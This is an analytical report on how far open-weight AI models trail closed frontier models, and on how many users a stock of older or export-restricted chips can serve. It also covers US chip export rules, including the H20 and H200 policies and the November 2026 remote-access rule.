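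Cyber skill is the one area where several organisations have separately measured how far open models lag behind the frontier. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and as a model from nearly seven months earlier on the long ones. AISI considers the long tasks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had strong abilities of the kind that Claude Mythos Preview had first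 shown five months earlier.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can finish. It campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy, but the figure is near the middle of the other estimates.

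| Who measured | Published | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 2–3.5 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 |
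| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, several domains | about 6 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6–7 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The estimates that rely most on public tests are among the shortest, and those that use private tests are mostly among the longest. For tasks that models haven't been specifically trained to do, a lag of six to ten months is probably a better guess than four.

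### Models that fit on one gaming card

The best open models have become far too large for a gaming card. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, its weights alone take 1.4 TB, as much memory as 44 RTX 5090s have. The time frontier capability takes to reach a single card therefore has to be measured separately.

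Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months comes from an August 2025 study. The study estimated the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card at the time, assuming 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 7 GB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GB for the software that runs the model. Under these assumptions, an RTX 4090, with 24 GB of memory, has room for about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090, with 32 GB, has room for about 40 billion. Epoch AI collected scores for open models within those limits, using independent tests over developers' own figures where both existed. It fitted one straight line to the record-setting small models and another to frontier models, then measured the average time between the lines.

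| Measure | Average lag of one-card models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Arena rating, from users' preferences | 12.4 months |

Individual models fit the pattern. For example, the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B in July 2025, and it scored 74 on GPQA Diamond, one point below OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024. On the Arena rating, where the average lag was longest, small models were also gaining fastest, at 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

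Repeating the study today would require different tests, because GPQA Diamond no longer distinguishes between strong models, which score in the 90s in CAISI's results. Epoch AI's research page, *Open-weight models*, lists no newer study of models running on a single card.

The ECI data allow a rough update. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that takes about 19 GB at 4 bits. Alibaba's hosted version, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 by April 2025, so the model was at least ten months behind. The comparable lag for open models of any size is six months under the strict rule. Having to fit on one card therefore seems to add about four months.

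That estimate has a wide margin of error. At the bottom of the range, the Qwen model would only match o3-mini from January 2025, and at the top it would beat GPT-5 from August. Alibaba may also run its hosted version with features that the downloadable one lacks. But a lag of around ten months is within the range that Epoch AI found in 2025, and there is no sign in these figures that the lag has shrunk.

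### The same laptop, two years apart

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives the clearest record of how better models increase what unchanged hardware can do. The most expensive MacBook Pro has had 128 GB of memory since late 2023. For five dates between May 2024 and May 2026, the author picked the smartest open-weight model that fit in that memory and ran at 5 tokens per second or faster. The chosen model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47 over that period.

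The laptops' memory bandwidth rose from 400 GB/s to 614 GB/s over three generations of chip. This made answers faster but didn't affect which models passed the speed test, because even the slowest laptop could read the 40 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model ten times a second.

Artificial Analysis changed the index twice during those two years, and the newer versions give lower scores because their tests are harder. The author converted all five scores to version 4.0 but gave no scores for closed models at the same dates. Epoch AI's one-card data fill most of that gap because they include scores for both small open models and closed models on a single older version of the index. Every small model in the table's third column also fits on the laptop.

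| Date | Author's pick for the laptop, version 4.0 | Best small open model, older version | Best closed model, older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B, 10 | Phi 3 Medium, 13 | GPT-4o, 30 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B, 16 | Qwen2.5 32B, 26 | o1-mini, 43 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B, 14 | QwQ-32B, 48 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59 |
| August to October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B, 33 | Qwen3 30B-A3B, 53 | GPT-5, 69 |
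| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 47 | | |

On the older version of the index, the small models gained 40 points between May 2024 and August 2025, and the best closed model gained 39. The gap was 17 points at the start, 11 in March 2025 and 16 at the end. A laptop owner could run a much better model each year, but it stayed about as far behind the frontier. The latest comparison is rougher because the scores come from different versions of the index. V4 Flash scored 47 on version 4.0 in May 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 a month later.

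The series also has a mistake in the middle. Its score falls from 16 to 14 in March 2025, although the laptop could still run the older, higher-scoring Qwen model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released that month, would have been an even better choice. At 4 bits it takes up about 18 GB, which the laptop of the time could read from memory about 30 times a second. The article attributes the jump from 14 to 33 to the arrival of mixture-of-experts models. That design did make large models much faster, but much of the gain in score had probably come earlier, from small models that learned to reason.

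The author describes the result as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's Law. The arithmetic is right for the index scores, but a score of 20 on a set of tests doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10. An index with easier questions would have shown a different rate.

### Speed and context at home

Benchmark scores don't measure how long the user waits. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At the 55 tokens per second estimated earlier for a 32-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, that takes about six minutes. At 5 tokens per second, the laptop article's minimum for counting a model as running on the machine, it takes over an hour.

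Epoch AI assumed 8,000 tokens of text, which is too few for such an answer. It estimates that at 20,000 tokens the cache grows to 16 GB and the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 shrinks from 40 billion parameters to about 26 billion. This objection has become weaker because recent designs need a much smaller cache than the study assumed. At 4 KB per layer for each token, a common figure today, a 64-layer model needs only about 5 GB for 20,000 tokens. Agents are a harder case because their prompts are long.

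The scores are also higher than a home user would get, because Artificial Analysis tests the full-precision versions that companies host. Home users run versions compressed to 4 bits or less per weight, which lose some accuracy, mostly on long documents and agent tasks.

Nobody has systematically tested the models that fit on one card on private benchmarks. If public benchmarks overstate their abilities as much as they overstate those of large open models, their true lag is well over a year. Epoch AI also counted only models that fit entirely on the card. Offloading part of a larger model, such as V4 Flash, would shorten the lag slightly for people willing to accept slower output, since V4 Flash scores barely higher than the best model that fits.

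### Whether the lag is growing

The studies disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate rose slightly, from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months in 2026. Ihle and co-authors found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since on both public and private tests. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from a peak of nearly 10 months in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

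Some of this disagreement comes from the starting point. DeepSeek V3, the model behind the 10-month peak, came out a month before R1. Unlike R1, it was not a reasoning model, so it looks very old on an index of today's hard tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lag moves in cycles because a closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then open developers work out how it was done and catch up.

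They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models take to match the first closed model of each era has halved every time. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. But GPT-5.2, from about the same time, scored higher on their tests, and open models took 6 months to match it. With only three eras, the choice of one model can determine whether the trend holds. They also say that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their own tests, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work.

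All these studies measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. Policymakers usually want to know how long open models will take to match today's closed ones, and the two lags are equal only if open and closed models both keep improving at a steady pace. Ihle and co-authors measure the time between a closed model crossing a threshold and an open model crossing it. They exclude thresholds that no open model has crossed yet, so a recent jump at the frontier doesn't affect the measured lag until an open model catches up.

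The frontier has made such a jump. On the ECI, it rose about 12 points in the year to April 2026, from o3's 147.3 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues, a gain of nearly 15 points in less than seven months and more than twice the earlier pace. A steady four-month lag would have left models that run on a gaming card about 4 points behind at the old pace and about 9 at the new one. So even if the lag in months stays the same, the gap in capability between those models and the best closed model is growing.

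Measuring from release dates also misses part of the lag. Epoch AI points out that closed developers don't always release their strongest models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Developers can use their own models before release, so open models may trail the leading laboratories' internal models by several months more than any of these studies found.

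### Older data-centre chips

No published study directly measures the lag on A100s, H20s or Huawei's Ascend chips. Other measurements can still put limits on the lag, because the same weights give the same answers, apart from small rounding differences, on any chip that can run them. A chip's age therefore matters only through memory, speed and software.

A single A100 lags the frontier by no more than a single RTX 5090 does, because it has more memory and slightly more bandwidth and can run anything the gaming card can. By public tests, that puts it about ten months behind the frontier in early 2026, or somewhat less. The extra memory makes less difference than it might, because even the 2-bit version of V4 Flash is slightly too big to fit.

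With enough A100s, an owner can run any open-weight model, so their lag behind the frontier can be close to that of open models in general. The number of chips needed has grown quickly. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights alone fill 18 A100s, and the text it processes needs more memory. Running it therefore takes at least three ordinary eight-chip servers and a good deal of traffic between them. A smaller open model on a single server is some months further behind but far easier to run.

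The H20 has more memory and bandwidth than the A100, so its lag should be no longer than the A100's. The lag on Ascend chips also includes the time engineers need to adapt each new kind of model. DeepSeek's models probably reach Ascend users with little extra delay, but other developers' models may take longer.

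## What US chip rules measure and whom they reach

US export rules sort AI chips mainly by how fast they do arithmetic. The rules did not cover memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate an answer, until 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, writes and enforces the rules. A company needs a licence to send a listed chip to China, and for most of these chips BIS refuses by default.

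### Total processing performance

BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The formula has a 2 because each operation is one multiplication plus one addition. An A100 can do 156 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The TFLOPS figure on data sheets, 312 for the A100, already includes both the multiplication and the addition, so a simpler way to get TPP is to multiply TFLOPS by the number of bits.

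Total processing performance (TPP) includes the bit length to make number formats roughly comparable. If formats give different results, the highest counts. The Rubin GPU gets 64,000 from its 16-bit speed and 140,000 from its 8-bit speed, so its TPP is 140,000. The formula ignores any speed a chip gains by skipping multiplications, so Rubin's advertised 4-bit figure does not count.

The second measure is performance density:

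performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Only silicon with modern (non-planar) transistors counts towards the area used to calculate density. Without the density measure, a manufacturer could split a large design into chips that each fall below the TPP limit, then link them in a server. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, but it would keep the full chip's density of 19.4.

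BIS set the thresholds in October 2023, and they define two classes of data-centre chip.

| Class | Chips it covers |
|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

The next table applies the formulas to NVIDIA's published peak speeds and die sizes.

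| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s |
| RTX 4090 | 330 × 16 | about 5,300 | 8.7 | 1.0 TB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 419 × 16 | about 6,700 | 8.9 | 1.8 TB/s |

The H20 falls just below the lower class on both measures, with a TPP 1.3% under the limit of 2,400 and a density under 3.2. NVIDIA did this by disabling most of the arithmetic units on a large H100-type die, which also lowers the density because the idle silicon still counts as area.

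The resulting chip has 15% of the H100's TPP and 119% of its memory bandwidth, so it is several times slower at training but slightly faster at generating text for one user. Its TPP is also lower than both gaming cards', although it has three times the RTX 5090's memory and more than twice its bandwidth. TPP is therefore a fair guide to what a chip adds to training but a poor guide to how fast it generates text.

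### From the A100 to the H20

The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a total chip-to-chip link speed of at least 600 GB/s. The A100 met both conditions. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with the same arithmetic speed but slower links, which Chinese companies could buy legally for about a year.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its test of chip-to-chip bandwidth and added one for performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. BIS said the new rules reinforced the 2022 controls on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

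The 2023 rules are looser for consumer chips. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt from these controls if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. For the few gaming cards above that line, BIS created a procedure in which the seller notifies it before shipping and BIS can object. The RTX 4090 was above the line, so NVIDIA brought out the RTX 4090D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700 and the same 24 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as the original. Guo ran V4 Flash on the 4090D, so its lower computing speed did not prevent it from running a very large model.

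In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor on data-centre chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers need HBM for their own accelerators, so the rule limits how much memory bandwidth and capacity a Chinese-made chip can have. *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the rule as one of a series that the outgoing Biden and new Trump administrations issued within a few months.

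In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. This was the first time memory bandwidth alone could bring a finished AI chip under the controls. NVIDIA wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July, the administration promised to grant licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

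By then Chinese officials had begun to discourage purchases of the H20. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA at the end of July over alleged security risks in the chip, and the authorities pressed large companies to justify buying it. NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The January 2026 rule and the H200

In December 2025, President Trump said that he would allow NVIDIA to sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Officials now decide case by case, rather than presuming denial, on applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example along with the H200, is just under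 both limits. NVIDIA's B200 is well over both.

An applicant has to meet a list of conditions:

- The chip must be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from American buyers.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment before export, to confirm that the chips perform as described.
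- The Chinese customer has to screen its own users, so that nobody on a US blacklist can use the chips remotely, and the applicant has to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faces a presumption of denial, as does anyone shipping the chip to China from a third country. BIS cites the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI as its reason, and says the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking America's.

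Critics of the rule included members of Congress from both parties, and their best argument is about the chip's arithmetic speed. The H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth, but 6.7 times its TPP. Moving from the H20 to the H200 speeds up answers for a single user by about a fifth and training by several times. The H200 also outperformed the Ascend 910C, the best chip Huawei was selling at the time, on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The cap on volume is generous too. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000, with the combined TPP of 3.3 million H20s. Much of the oversight also depends on Chinese customers policing their own users.

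NVIDIA and the administration argued that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers on American hardware and software and takes orders from Huawei. The United States would still hold back the chips that matter most, since a Rubin GPU has almost nine times the H200's TPP and four times its bandwidth. They also argued that licensed sales would be easier to monitor than smuggled ones, and that the revenue would pay for American research.

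The revenue argument looks weak at the end of 2026. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing, NVIDIA's sales doubled in a year. Its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China. The argument about Huawei has hardly been tested, because China has been reluctant to buy. In February 2026, NVIDIA told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that NVIDIA had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would let any in.

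It is unclear how many H200s reached Chinese buyers under licence after that, but the trade has now stopped. On 17 November, NVIDIA's finance chief and interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on a call that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper data-centre products, which include the H20 and H200, to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The January policy still allows licensed sales, but NVIDIA was the main company using it.

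### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country, such as Malaysia or Singapore, and use it remotely. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

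BIS released a rule to close this route on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting around the existing limits through data centres in third countries. (An executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI.)

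The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attaches the licence requirement to the hardware and still does not treat renting out a chip as an export in itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a listed chip needs a licence if they know that it is going to a data centre that will give a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. The bureau decides licence applications case by case.

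The limits depend on who the customer is and cover data centres "wherever located". A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described the limits as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

Under the rule, as summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a volume is significant when it exceeds 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Based on each chip's TPP, that is about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 86 Rubin GPUs, so one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs falls below the threshold and two racks exceed it. Data centres count as linked if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.

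The requirement also applies after a chip's sale. If an operator bought chips for European customers and later rents out more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change, even if it was not a party to the original export.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot take back chips already in Johor or Jakarta, so its leverage over these operators comes mostly from their need for the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of the operators' earlier arrangements contestable.

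A separate part of the rule adds licence requirements for shipping listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own sites in those countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

The market reacted quickly to the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites reports that NVIDIA told its manufacturers to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary of the firm's work (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

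### Training and inference under the remote-access rule

In its summary of the rule, BIS mentions only training, saying the restrictions will make it harder for companies from the listed countries to "train advanced SI models". In the background section, it describes computing power that companies could use for "training or running" such models. The licence requirement covers both uses because it depends on how much computing power the customer gets. A customer needs a licence for 1,000 H100s whether the chips train a model or answer users' questions.

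The rule exempts one kind of use, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but does not cover chatbots or coding agents.

The threshold probably restricts training more than inference. A Chinese developer that rented 758 H100s, just under the limit, and ran them at a third of their peak 16-bit speed would need about six months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. A run of 10^27 operations, probably about the scale of today's largest, would take more than a century. The chips in a training run must work together, so the developer cannot avoid the limit by renting small groups of chips in ten countries.

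A company could split an inference service across several countries by renting 700 H100s in each from separate operators and serving local customers from each site. It would have to keep the sites independent, because balancing users between data centres is one of the things that makes them linked, and BIS may read "linked" broadly. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move their training home and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If that happens, the rule will have had roughly the effect described in its summary, but Chinese companies will still be able to sell AI services abroad.

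The threshold also does little to prevent distillation. The same 758 H100s could train the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on its 805,000 examples in about three hours.

### What the rules do not reach

The A100s, H800s and H20s that Chinese companies bought legally still work, and no licence governs what their owners run on them, though BIS can refuse to license replacements. China also has chips that arrived illegally. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips.

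Their public evidence is trade statistics. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there, so most of them must pass through other countries. Servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. The figures do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, which are legal to sell. SemiAnalysis also sells detailed versions of this data. But the price is hard to explain without AI chips, and even if the estimate is several times too high, the real number would still be large.

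**Consumer cards.** Anyone outside the embargoed countries can buy an RTX 5090 without involving BIS, though it is less clear how the new requirements in the five added countries affect gaming cards. Gaming cards sold in China must have a TPP below 4,800 unless the seller uses the notification procedure. The rules set no separate limit on these cards' memory. Laptops are further below the thresholds than gaming cards.

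**Chips from Chinese factories.** BIS cannot license a sale from Huawei to Alibaba, so it tries to limit the supply through controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM, and through rules for foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. A factory outside China has to presume that an advanced processor is a listed AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and the November rule removed some of the ways designers with Chinese ties could show this. In May 2025, BIS also warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. The warning may deter buyers in other countries, but it has little force in China.

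**Computing power inside the United States.** Chinese companies may still build data centres on American soil and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The remote-access rule requires licences for exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the country. American authorities can inspect and shut down such a site, which they cannot do in China, so this gap is less serious than its size suggests.

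**Model weights and answers.** In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models and created a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights. Even the Diffusion Rule exempted weights that a developer had published. The chip rules place no limit on the answers that an American company's hosted model gives, so stopping unauthorised distillation is up to the companies.

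Open weights combine with the other gaps in the rules. Once DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes a model's weights, a Chinese company can run the model without a new US licence on A100s from 2022, Ascends, 4090Ds or a few hundred rented H100s in Brazil.

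## How much use a stock of older chips can support

A company with older chips and a downloaded model can put the model to work, but how many people it can serve is a separate question. Most of the answer is in one formula:

tokens per day = chips × tokens per second per chip × share of time busy × 86,400

The last number is the seconds in a day. Tokens per second per chip is the hard number to pin down, because it depends on the model, the length of the prompts, the software and how many users share the chip. Companies rarely publish it, but DeepSeek did so for NVIDIA's H800 in early 2025 and for Huawei's Ascend 950 in December 2026.

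### DeepSeek's service in early 2025

In the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips, and on 278 machines at the peak. At night, DeepSeek's researchers used the spare machines. These figures come from DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's own account.

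Repeated text, such as the earlier turns of a conversation, made up 342 billion (56%) of the input tokens. DeepSeek stores the KV cache for this text on disk and reloads it, so a repeated token needs almost no computation.

Some machines only read prompts and others only wrote answers. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that a reading machine handled 73,700 tokens per second, including repeats, and a writing machine produced 14,800. These figures only fit the daily totals if they describe a machine of eight H800s, though the repost gives them for a single chip. At those rates, the day's traffic needs about 95 reading machines and 131 writing machines, which together almost exactly match the reported average.

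Each chip reading input therefore processed about 800 million tokens a day, and each chip writing output produced about 160 million. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each writing chip served around 90 users at once. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole service cost $87,072 a day, or 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of reading input.

By May 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described an open-source system on 96 H100s that nearly matched DeepSeek's efficiency. On 2,000-token prompts, each eight-chip machine processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second.

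### A hundred million chat users, or a million agents

DeepSeek's daily averages allow a rough estimate for other services. The assumptions are:

- **Model and software.** The service runs a model of R1's size with DeepSeek's software of early 2025.
- **Chat users.** Each person sends ten requests a day, with 6,000 tokens in and 800 out. Those are about the averages on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. As at DeepSeek, 56% of the input is repeated, and average load is 82% of the peak.
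- **Agents.** Each agent works around the clock and writes a million tokens a day, which means writing at 20 tokens per second a little over half the time. It reads 25 tokens for each one it writes.
- **H20s.** An H20 writes as fast as an H800, because it has slightly more memory bandwidth, but reads at 15% of the speed, in line with its 8-bit arithmetic.

| Workload | H800s needed | H20s needed |
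|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service, February 2025 | 2,200 | 7,500 |
| 100 million daily chat users | 15,000 | 68,000 |
| 1 million agents, 97% of input repeated | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 million agents, 56% of input repeated | 38,000 | 216,000 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 at answering a single user, but in DeepSeek's own service one H800 would have done the work of more than three H20s. Nearly all of the difference comes from processing input text. The share of input that repeats earlier text therefore matters a lot to anyone with older chips, because a service can reuse stored results for that text instead of processing it again.

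On these assumptions, the million or more H20s that NVIDIA produced in 2024 could serve chat to about 1.5 billion people a day, which is more than the population of China. The same chips could support between 5 million and 50 million agents.

The table probably understates the number of chips agents need when models use ordinary caches. DeepSeek's users averaged about 5,000 tokens of cache in early 2025, and agents often have 20 times that. With the cache design of Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, a 98,000-token conversation takes about 3 GB, all of which the chip has to read on every pass. That would limit an H800 to about 1,100 tokens per second unless the model drafted several tokens at a time. The compressed caches of DeepSeek's V4 models remove most of this slowdown. The V4 Flash models also use far fewer weights per token than R1, so the table overstates the number of chips they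 need.

### Cheaper tokens, more tokens per task

Reasoning models raised the number of tokens per question because they write out long reasoning. Agents raised it much further because the program sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. Coding agents average roughly 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per step. At that rate, a DeepSWE task of 150 steps uses 3.9 million tokens, nearly 600 times as many as a chat request of 6,800 tokens.

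Prices have fallen over the same period. gu-log's blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises an analysis by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who found that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that pace, three to four years of price cuts would offset a 600-fold rise in tokens.

That gap is much smaller when most of the input is repeated text. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million new input tokens for V4.1 Flash and 0.02 yuan per million repeated ones, according to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026). If 97% of the agent's input is repeated, the input for the whole task costs about 30 times as much as one chat prompt, although it contains over 600 times as many tokens.

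The newest models have not followed the same path. When V4 came out in April 2026, V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and V4 Flash $0.28, while OpenAI charged $30 for its model and Anthropic $25 (Fortune, 2026). Both American companies had raised prices and rationed use to cope with demand. Chinese developers had also raised prices and withdrawn subscriptions with unlimited use.

DeepSeek said it expected to cut the price of V4 Pro later in the year, as Huawei made more Ascend 950s. This strongly suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips rather than customers.

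### What the world's newest chips could serve

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world could produce if its Blackwell chips were used only for inference. The estimate covers two types of Blackwell GPU, of which NVIDIA had sold a combined 3.4 million by the end of 2025. These chips provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

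The calculation assumes that a batch of requests takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is slower. Epoch AI compared the predictions with 111 measured runs and found that real systems reach about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth. The last column of the table converts the results into the number of agents that each write a million tokens a day.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Agents supported |
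|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 520 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 43 million |

Epoch AI estimated demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do. These engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. At the longest prompts, the chips could not meet most of that range. Supply grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand appears to grow about 10-fold. The demand growth figure is less reliable because it is based on token counts from Google and other providers, without information on how large the models were.

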